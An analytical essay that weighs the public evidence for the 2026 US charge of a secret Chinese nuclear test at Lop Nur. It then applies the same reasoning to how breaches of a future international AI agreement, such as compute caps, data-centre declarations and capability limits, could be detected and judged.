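If true and false charges are resolved at different rates, the apparent error rate could be too high or too low. Suppose a government makes 100 charges and 90 are true, so the true error rate is 10 per cent. If conclusive evidence emerges for 10 per cent of the true charges and 50 per cent of the false ones, the public will see nine correct charges and five mistakes, an apparent error rate of 36 per cent. If those percentages are reversed, because guilty states can confess but innocent ones struggle to prove that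 they have nothing, the public will see 45 correct charges and one mistake, an apparent error rate of about 2 per cent. Nobody can calculate the true error rate from the table, because nobody knows how often true and false charges are eventually resolved.

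## The 2026 accusation that China tested a nuclear weapon

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the State Department's under secretary for arms control accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. Speaking at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a UN-backed negotiating forum, he said one test took place on 22 June 2020. China denies the charge. Outsiders have to rely on seismic records, a few satellite pictures and what American officials have chosen to disclose, because no defector or archive has settled the matter.

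The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. In the meantime, the main nuclear powers have promised not to test. China is known to have carried out 45 tests, the last in 1996. Its test site is at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang.

### From concern to accusation

In its August 2019 compliance report, the State Department judged that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). "Tests or experiments" could include subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows because they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The department did not conclude that China had broken a commitment. In 2020, it again raised only concerns about Lop Nur, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance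 Charges*.

The U.S. State Department reported no new adherence issues in the April 2025 edition of its annual report. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* quotes the main sentence, that the United States "remains concerned about China and Russia's adherence to their respective moratoria", and points out that no edition had listed a test in June 2020.

Ten months later, DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, dropped the qualifiers. China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests", he said, "including preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He said it had conducted "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. DiNanno had said only that China prepared for tests of hundreds of tons, though a listener could easily take "such" to mean that the 2020 test was that large. A reporter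 later asked Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary in charge of the compliance bureau, whether China had carried out any tests that large. Yeaw said he had no more information.

| Date | American wording on China | American wording on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Probably" carried out weapon-related "tests or experiments" | "Probably" not observing its moratorium to a zero-yield standard |
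| 2020 | Activities at Lop Nur raise concerns | Has conducted experiments with a nuclear yield |
| April 2025 | "Remains concerned" about adherence | "Remains concerned"; earlier reports assessed that it conducted supercritical tests |
| February 2026 | "Has conducted nuclear explosive tests", one of them on 22 June 2020 | Has failed to maintain its moratorium |

Until 2026, the department consistently reported that Russia was not keeping to its moratorium but said only that China's conduct raised concerns, as Rodgers and Bermudez note in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. But neither the 2020 report nor DiNanno identified a particular Russian test, so when Russia's deputy foreign minister denied any deviation from the moratorium, outsiders had nothing specific to check his denial against. The newer charge against China included a date, and officials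 soon added a time.

### What the instruments recorded

Yeaw gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). A monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 universal time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He said that it did not look like an earthquake, and that it was a single blast, whereas mines fire their charges in rapid succession. He also said it was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs" that the explosion was nuclear.

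Nothing in the public record supports the conclusion that the event was nuclear. Seismometers measure ground motion, and tens of tonnes of conventional explosive would move the ground much as a nuclear blast of that size would. American scientists rely on this similarity when they set off conventional explosives underground to learn what a hidden nuclear test would look like.

Six days later Yeaw was more cautious, telling the Geneva conference that the event was "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). If he was using the intelligence agencies' scale, the seismic evidence alone puts the chance of any explosion, and therefore of a nuclear test, at no more than 80 per cent. The possibility that the explosion was chemical lowers the chance of a nuclear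 test further.

The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, made two statements. On 6 February its head said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date. After Yeaw published the alleged time, Floyd (2026) said that it had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". These events were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify nuclear explosions, and he said the data alone could not show their cause. The two statements are compatible because the first answered reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, but many readers probably misread it as clearing China.

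The second event complicates the American account because Yeaw described a single explosion. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* quotes an article explaining that an underground cavity can collapse soon after a blast and cause a second jolt. But a collapse should happen in the same place as the blast, and the coordinates the CTBTO gave for the two events are about 60 km apart. Both are more than 100 km from the old test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). These distances may mean little, because locations for such weak signals are rough. An 8-degree error in the measured direction of the waves at Makanchi would shift the estimated location of an event at that range by about 100 km.

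NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, independently found the 09:18 signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can point to an explosion because a blast pushes outwards while an earthquake mostly slips sideways. But earthquakes sometimes produce the same pattern, particularly in the records of a single station. NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" a nuclear test. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish institute PISM.

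#### A search for smaller events

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist, looked for events that the CTBTO's routine processing might have missed. The routine method flags signals that stand out from the background noise. Kitov instead compared the records with the waveforms of 76 known events in the region, a technique that can find signals about ten times weaker. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports 30 candidate events between 21 and 23 June, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came at hours that suggested mining and other industrial work, and he did not identify a nuclear test.

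His study is weaker evidence for China's position than it may seem. He did not know the alleged time, so he did not specifically examine 09:18. The method works best when the known event is within several kilometres of the one sought, but he chose his known events from a grid with points 1.5 degrees (more than 100 km) apart. They all came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, so none was one of China's declared nuclear tests.

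Kitov's count is more useful for judging whether the match was a coincidence. His search area was slightly larger than France and had about ten candidate events a day. If American intelligence had identified only the day, analysts would almost certainly have found a small event to match. If it had identified the minute in advance, the chance of an accidental match would have been about 0.7 per cent, and lower still for an event near Lop Nur. Officials have not said whether secret information led them to the signal or they found the signal first, and its value as evidence depends heavily on which happened.

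#### Satellite pictures

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Washington think tank CSIS, compared commercial images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and rightly called the result inconclusive. The site is large, and China could have used another part of it or left no marks visible from above. Workers would also have dug a test chamber well before the test, possibly before the first image.

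They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found no events at the site. The one sizeable event in the region that day, of about magnitude 4, occurred about 200 km away, 80 minutes after the alleged test. Neither they nor Kitov thought it was the test.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in the middle of a large underground chamber instead of tightly against the rock. The blast spreads through the open space before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them less sharply and sends out a weaker seismic wave than an ordinary underground test would.

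The reduction factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the signal. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which reported a record factor of 70, for a test in a salt dome, and predicted 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities, for which the factor was only 5 to 10.

Ben Dando of NORSAR said that a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT without decoupling (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The table multiplies two possible readings by the published factors.

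| Conditions | Factor | True yield if the signal suggests 10 tonnes | True yield if it suggests 30 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device against the rock | 1 | 10 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 | 50–100 tonnes | 150–300 tonnes |
| Large chamber in hard rock | 20–40 | 200–400 tonnes | 600–1,200 tonnes |
| Chamber in salt | 70 | 700 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |

The same signal is therefore consistent with a yield anywhere from 10 tonnes to over 2,000 tonnes. Yeaw accepted that nobody could determine the yield from the magnitude. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but they do not identify a salt deposit thick enough for a chamber. Liang points out that China conducted its past tests there in granite and other rock, so the decoupling factors for hard rock are probably the better guide.

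Decoupling is difficult to do well. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion requires removing about 33,500 cubic metres of rock to make a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. In hard rock, radioactive gas may also leak through cracks and reveal the test. These difficulties make a large hidden test less plausible, but a 100-tonne test would need only about a tenth of the space.

Decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion, explains why the evidence for a real test might be weak, but it is not evidence that a test took place. A faint signal could come from either a decoupled test or a small earthquake. Treating decoupling as evidence of a test would be related to a mistake American analysts made about Iraq.

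### What counts as a nuclear test

Beyond the factual disputes over the signal and the chamber, there is legal uncertainty about what the treaty forbids. The United States reads it as a ban on any nuclear yield and draws the line at supercritical experiments, in which each round of atomic fissions causes a larger one and the chain reaction grows. In a subcritical experiment, the chain reaction dies out. Hydronuclear experiments go only slightly over the line and release little energy. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, treats these as violations of a zero-yield ban.

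The treaty's text does not define a nuclear explosion. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all shared the zero-yield understanding. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told Michigan Public (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. Both could be right, because a government can accept an understanding during negotiations and later take advantage of the fact that the text omits it. In Geneva, China's ambassador said his country had "never" done anything that violates the treaty. If China privately uses a looser reading, that statement could be true even if it had conducted a hydronuclear experiment.

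This uncertainty matters less for the 2020 event than for very small experiments, including some of those that Russia may have conducted. A nuclear blast that registered clearly 720 km away would probably have had a yield of at least several tonnes of TNT, which would be hard to call anything but an explosion. If someone proved that the signal came from a nuclear device, most of the legal argument about yield would become irrelevant.

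It is less clear which commitment China would have broken. The treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including China and the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty still has a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, and breaching that duty would be a violation. China's moratorium is a political commitment, so breaking it would be non-adherence. Liang describes DiNanno's speech as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno spoke of violating both "moratoria" and "test ban commitments" and did not say which he meant. The 2025 report referred more exactly to adherence, which avoids the question of whether one small test defeats the purpose of a treaty that is not in force.

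### Why the wording changed

New seismic data cannot explain the change, because the Makanchi station recorded the signal in 2020. The United States may have obtained other evidence since then. KRDO reports that a former senior official told CNN that information about the 2020 test had been declassified. According to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, the Washington Post reported in March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years.

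Better analysis is another possible explanation. Rodgers and Bermudez point to American experiments with buried conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023. Analysts may have learned from these what a muffled test looks like and then re-examined the 2020 records. This would fit Yeaw's remark about comparisons with past explosions, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

The clearest evidence is for a change of policy, which probably explains why officials spoke in February 2026. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno presented the charge against China as an explanation of what the president had meant, and used it to argue for a new arms control agreement that would include China. This evidence does not show whether officials had only recently become convinced of the charge.

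The April 2025 report is of limited help in answering that because its public text is incomplete. There was some reason for the report to leave out an event in 2020, but it does mention "previously identified adherence issues" on testing. Either the department had not yet concluded that China had tested, or it had put the conclusion in a classified annex.

### China's denial and later events

On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and a "fabrication of pretexts" for new American tests. Trump's announcement made the claim about pretexts somewhat more plausible, but his energy secretary had said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Governments can have self-serving reasons to publicize something true, so the accusation about Lop Nur could be correct even if the United States wanted a pretext.

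Yeaw replied that he had examined the data himself, and he challenged China to "come clean". He said that Washington had sent cables about it to Beijing and Moscow. In Geneva he added that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. This is a fair complaint, because closer stations would have made the 2020 signal easier to interpret. But refusing them did not breach the moratorium, whereas Iran's refusals broke its duty to cooperate under its safeguards agreement.

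The dispute was still unresolved in October, when Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that the available data were inconclusive.

On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve detection of decoupled tests. The explosion took place in an artificial chamber 300 metres down, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. Scientists measured ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and tracer gases. In announcing the experiment, NNSA (2026) wrote that the United States had "determined" that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. The State Department's definition of a violation uses the same verb, but NNSA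 cited only DiNanno's speech, in which he had not used it.

The experiment may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, and it also illustrates an innocent explanation for the signal. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may have wanted to learn what a decoupled explosion looks like, which it could have done legally with chemical explosives, as the United States did.

In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported that the contacts were preliminary and informal, and covered possible visits to test sites. The offer weakens the suggestion that China rejects all openness about its nuclear work, although a laboratory tour would reveal nothing about Lop Nur.

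Visits could make future tests harder to hide but would probably not settle the 2020 case. The radioactive gases that inspectors look for have since decayed. Longer-lived traces might remain in a chamber, but China would have to let inspectors find and open it. Inspectors would then have to distinguish its contents from the remains of China's declared tests. A joint experiment like the one in 1988 would help less than it did then, because the main question at Lop Nur is whether a nuclear explosion happened at all, rather than how large it was.

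### The grade that the public evidence supports

The public evidence supports an adherence concern. NORSAR found a signal with some features of an explosion, from roughly the right region. China also has a motive, since it has far less test data than the United States and is expanding its arsenal. Satellite images show tunnelling and construction at Lop Nur in recent years. Together, this evidence gives reason to believe that China may have broken its moratorium, which is more than a lack of information. But it does not justify a finding of non-adherence, because an earthquake or a chemical explosion could have produced the signal.

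To support DiNanno's charge, the classified evidence would have to show that the explosion was nuclear. Fresh radioactive debris would be the best proof. An intercepted report of the test's results or a reliable source inside the programme could also be enough, especially if it gave the time of the explosion before analysts looked for a signal. DiNanno's claim that the Chinese military "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments" suggests that officials have such an intercept or source, since seismic data could not show what the military believed, but he may have inferred the belief from the secrecy.

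Yeaw declined to tell reporters whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. PISM infers high confidence because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. This inference is weak because members seldom dispute secret evidence in public, and many accepted the case against Iraq. Officials may well have good reasons for the charge that they cannot reveal, but they could have stated the agencies' confidence level without exposing a source, as they did over the attack on Navalny.

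## What evidence of a breach of an AI agreement would show

No binding international agreement limits AI development. A search of public sources up to early December 2026 found only drafts and proposals, so there are no past accusations to compare with later evidence. But researchers have studied how governments could check compliance with such limits, and AI companies have started to publish some measurements of their own models. These studies and measurements give a fair idea of the evidence an accuser would have.

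### The limits that people have proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it calls the treaty's numerical thresholds guesses and suggests that such details might go into separate arrangements, as inspection details did under the NPT. Other proposals are narrower, and together they contain four main kinds of limit.

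| Limit | What someone could observe | Who could observe it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Number of chips, power use, length of the run | Intelligence agencies from outside; inspectors on site | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Duty to declare data centres | Buildings, electricity supply, chip sales | Intelligence agencies, electricity companies, chip makers | Untraced chips; other sites that look similar |
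| Ban on certain training | Training data and code | Inspectors with access; employees | Small amounts of forbidden training leave little physical trace |
| Limit on capability | Test scores; how well a model predicts text | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Results depend on the test, and developers can manipulate some of them |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ways of checking compliance by whether they need the other state's consent. A government can use satellites and spies without that consent. Inspections require it, and some methods also require special features in the chips.

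The most detailed survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They describe six largely independent "layers": security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually use these to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. For now, they expect a determined state could get round the three technical layers, and rate the effectiveness of the other three as "unclear". They give 90 per cent only as an example of the confidence in a state's compliance that a verifier might accept.

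A state complies only if it has described its declared computing accurately, that computing follows the rules, its known data centres do no secret work, and it has no secret data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever route carries the lowest risk. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false descriptions but only 40 per cent of secret data centres, the chance of catching a well-planned breach is about 40 per cent. Adding detection methods helps if they are independent. Two methods that would each find a secret data centre 40 per cent of the time would together find it 64 per cent of the time.

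### Undeclared data centres

Breaching a duty to declare data centres would leave the clearest evidence. An accuser would only have to show that a large AI data centre existed and that the state had not declared it, regardless of what the chips there had computed. The finding against Syria over its undeclared reactor rested on the same kind of evidence.

Finding the data center is the hard part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, draw about 130 megawatts. A site with 50,000 would need about 65 megawatts. That much demand is hard to hide from an electricity company, but it is not unusual for heavy industry.

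*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses chip production to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. Manufacturers have made an estimated 20.2 million AI chips, and researchers can match 15.7 million of those to an owner. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of a secret cluster, and 20 times the size of a 50,000-chip site. The paper describes a 100,000-chip site as difficult to conceal but does not rule one out.

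The million missing chips may be spread among thousands of honest owners with poor records, so they are not evidence of a secret data centre. Analysts similarly made the mistake of taking gaps in Iraq's accounts to mean that it was hiding weapons.

Inspectors could also visit possible sites at random. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many visits they would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding part of a secret network in the United States. If one of 1,000 possible sites were a secret data centre, inspectors would have to visit 950 of them. If the network had ten sites, about 260 visits would be enough.

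According to the same study, a rational state cheats only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the chance of escaping, multiplied by the gain. If the penalty and the gain are equal, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is four times the penalty, the chance of detection has to be 80 per cent. A state that expected a decisive advantage from advanced AI might therefore not be deterred by inspections that would probably catch it.

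### What a power meter can show

Power use can also help show what a data centre is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. As of April 2026, it found no published study of how often a test based on power use would wrongly identify training. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presented a detector but used simulated power records, so the error rates may not hold in real data centres.

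The rate of false alarms matters a great deal because most data centres would be complying. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Suppose that the operators of all 500 declare that they do no training, that one declaration is false, and that a test flags 95 per cent of sites with false declarations and 5 per cent of sites with true ones. The test would probably flag the site with the false declaration, along with about 25 compliant sites. Any one flagged site would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being in breach, so a flag would be a good reason to inspect the site but very weak grounds for an accusation.

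At a declared data centre, inspectors could install their own power meters to estimate how many operations the chips had performed. Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying the power use at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, then adding up the results over time. But this ratio changes with the type of work, the speed of the chips and the cooling, so inspectors might get one answer if they assume the chips were training a model and another if they assume the chips were running a finished one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) offers a way to calculate the maximum amount of hidden computing consistent with a power record, but that maximum does not show what the operator actually did.

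Inspectors could instead compare the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. They would have to assume a utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high figure so that an efficient cheat cannot hide spare capacity, but they acknowledge that this could cause false alarms.

The false alarms could be large. Suppose an honest but inefficient company runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 72 million chip-hours, at 30 per cent utilisation. If inspectors assume 50 per cent, they will calculate that the declared work needed only 43.2 million chip-hours, and the company will seem to have hidden the output of 20,000 chips for all 60 days. A cautious assumption can produce a false charge, as it did with Soviet nuclear yields. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a utilisation that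 companies can achieve in practice, and help honest operators to reach it.

### A suspected run on 50,000 chips

A cap on training compute is harder to enforce than a duty to declare, because the accuser has to show how much computing took place. Suppose that an agreement sets a limit of 10^26 operations for training one model, and analysts suspect a state of an undeclared run. They estimate that it used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 60 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is:

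50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

The best estimate is 4 per cent over the limit. But the analysts are unsure of all three of their main figures.

| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Total operations | 0.24 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The run could have used anywhere from a quarter of the limit to twice the limit. The extremes are improbable, since all three figures would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the middle of the range also favours the accused state. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three errors are independent, the chance that the run exceeded the limit is about 26 per cent. If values near the best estimates are more likely than those at the ends (a triangular distribution), the chance is about 31 per cent.

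The best estimate is over the limit, but the probability of a breach is below one half because 40 per cent utilisation and 60 days are both near the top of their ranges, which leaves more room for error below them than above. An official who saw only the figure of 1.04 × 10^26 would probably conclude that a breach was more likely than not, when the right word on the intelligence agencies' scale would be "unlikely".

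Even if analysts knew for certain that 50,000 chips ran for 60 days, they could not tell whether the run passed the limit. The total could still be anywhere from 0.52 to 1.30 × 10^26, and it would exceed the limit only if utilisation was above about 38.6 per cent, which a satellite cannot measure. Baker and colleagues write that training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent, which would point to a breach, but a team working in secret with unfamiliar equipment might do much worse. The operator's own records would show whether the run passed the limit, and an engineer who had worked on it might also know.

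The calculation also assumes that the chips were training one model, but they might have been serving customers or running many small experiments. If analysts are 70 per cent sure that the chips were training one model, the chance of a breach falls from about 31 to 22 per cent.

There would also be legal uncertainty about which operations count toward a limit. Developers sometimes have chips repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result, and a limit could count those repeats or ignore them. Chips can also do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and an agreement would have to say whether a less precise operation counts the same as a more precise one. Developers increasingly use existing models to write training material for new ones. If a state used 0.9 × 10^26 operations for the training itself and 0.2 × 10^26 to generate the material, whether it broke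 the limit would depend on whether the agreement counted both, even if inspectors had every record.

Finally, evidence of the run would not show who was responsible. A company might have acted without its government's knowledge, or rented the chips from a cloud provider that did not know what they were for. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report breaches that they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report would count against them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Albania and the mines in its waters.

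### How far outside estimates can be wrong

The ranges in the example are assumptions, but recent evidence suggests that real estimates can be consistently too high or too low. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing needed to train its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer.

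Averaging outsiders' estimates does not reduce an error they all share, such as the one the Nevada formula introduced by making every Soviet test look too large. If the analysts in the example were overestimating by 50%, the true figure would be about 0.69 × 10^26, well within the limit. Seismologists could eventually work out a correction from explosions of known size, but McCandlish gave a ceiling for most models rather than a figure for each, which is not enough to calculate a correction.

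The error may not affect every method. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Greater efficiency would mislead anyone who infers training compute from a model's capabilities, but it would matter less for an estimate based on counting chips. Anthropic's claim is about itself and outsiders cannot check it, but it is somewhat more believable because McCandlish used it to argue for stricter regulation that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

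He proposed lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, because the higher figure misses some capable models. If the agreement in the example used the lower limit, the same evidence would be decisive, since even the lowest estimate, 0.24 × 10^26, is 2.4 times that limit. But a run on 5,000 chips would then be borderline, and a data centre of that size is much easier to hide.

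The news worried some supporters of an agreement. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring compute, because an unmonitored group might soon be able to gather enough computing power for a dangerous model. backslashN added that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so it does not leave out most of the models' learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, and that the most powerful ones may have used more. Both points seem right. A cap on compute could still catch the largest projects, but staying under it would be weaker evidence that a model was harmless.

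### Bans on certain training

Some proposals would ban certain kinds of training at any scale, such as training on dangerous biological data or for particular military purposes. Observation from outside a data centre would not reveal a breach, because chips use power in much the same way whatever the data is about.

Inspectors would need to examine the training data and code. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. A developer could add forbidden data using so little computing that the checks would miss it. The harm may also depend little on the amount of data, if a small set of laboratory results is enough to teach a model something dangerous.

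That makes employees the most promising source. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a breach, though a government might limit the forbidden work to a few loyal staff. Rewards for informants also give people a reason to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only for reports that can be independently confirmed. The case of the Iraqi informant Curveball, who made up claims about mobile biological weapons labs, supports that rule.

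### Limits on capability

A limit on what models can do would aim more directly at the danger. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it, so nobody can yet say what would count as a breach.

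They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. AI researchers often use an equivalent figure, pretraining loss, which they measure after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers.

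Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found serious problems with this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's own scale of general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 to o3's 149, but a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first because its loss was lower.

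A proven breach of such a limit might therefore involve the weaker of two models. Kaplan also thinks developers could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. He works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and created the scale used for the scores. His criticism is also less damaging to OpenAI's actual proposal, because Pachocki wanted limits based on loss together with other measurements.

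Outsiders would find the number hard to check in any case, because companies usually release the finished model, while loss describes an earlier version that they keep private. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports another warning from Kaplan, that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The published figures show how fast each company is improving but not which has the lower loss. An agreement would need a common set of test texts, and inspectors would have to run the test themselves.

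### A judgement with most of its best evidence redacted

Kaplan would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this at Anthropic in 2026, with far better access than a foreign government could expect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

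They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main calculation, which used a combined score from many tests, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

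Suppose an agreement had barred companies from exceeding 1.5 times the earlier rate. The main estimate would point to a breach, but the lower end of its interval would be exactly at the limit, and the estimate that included other developers would be below it. If the agreement covered only the speed-up due to AI, a breach would be more doubtful still, because METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and called that judgement substantially uncertain. Summaries can easily omit such qualifications. AP (2026) described the result as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, while the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reported the range and mentioned the redactions.

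Those redactions removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers of a State Department finding seldom learn that much about what officials left out.

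But the effect is similar to that of secret intelligence, since readers have to trust people who saw evidence they cannot see. It is worse in one respect, because the company under examination decided how much to reveal. A government that accuses another state makes that decision itself, and can release more if the charge is important enough. If an agreement also let the accused party decide, that party could withhold the strongest evidence against it from everyone except the inspectors.

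Full publication might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But after weeks inside the company, METR's evaluators could say only that it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

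Baker and colleagues propose protecting secrets during inspections by having a secure computer examine the confidential data and report only whether the developer passed. That might persuade companies and governments to allow much closer checks. The method would suit a clear rule, such as a ban on a particular dataset, better than a judgement like METR's, where the experts disagree about what the evidence means. If the developer failed, the accusing government would have only that result to show its allies.

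## How breaches of an AI agreement could be graded

### What existing proposals contain

Researchers have written much more about detecting a breach of an AI agreement than about judging one. *How to Catch a GPU* lists dispute resolution among the components of an agreement but covers only the technical mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their survey. A limited search of public sources in early December 2026 found no proposal for graded findings on AI, or draft that sets how strong the evidence must be to find a state in breach.

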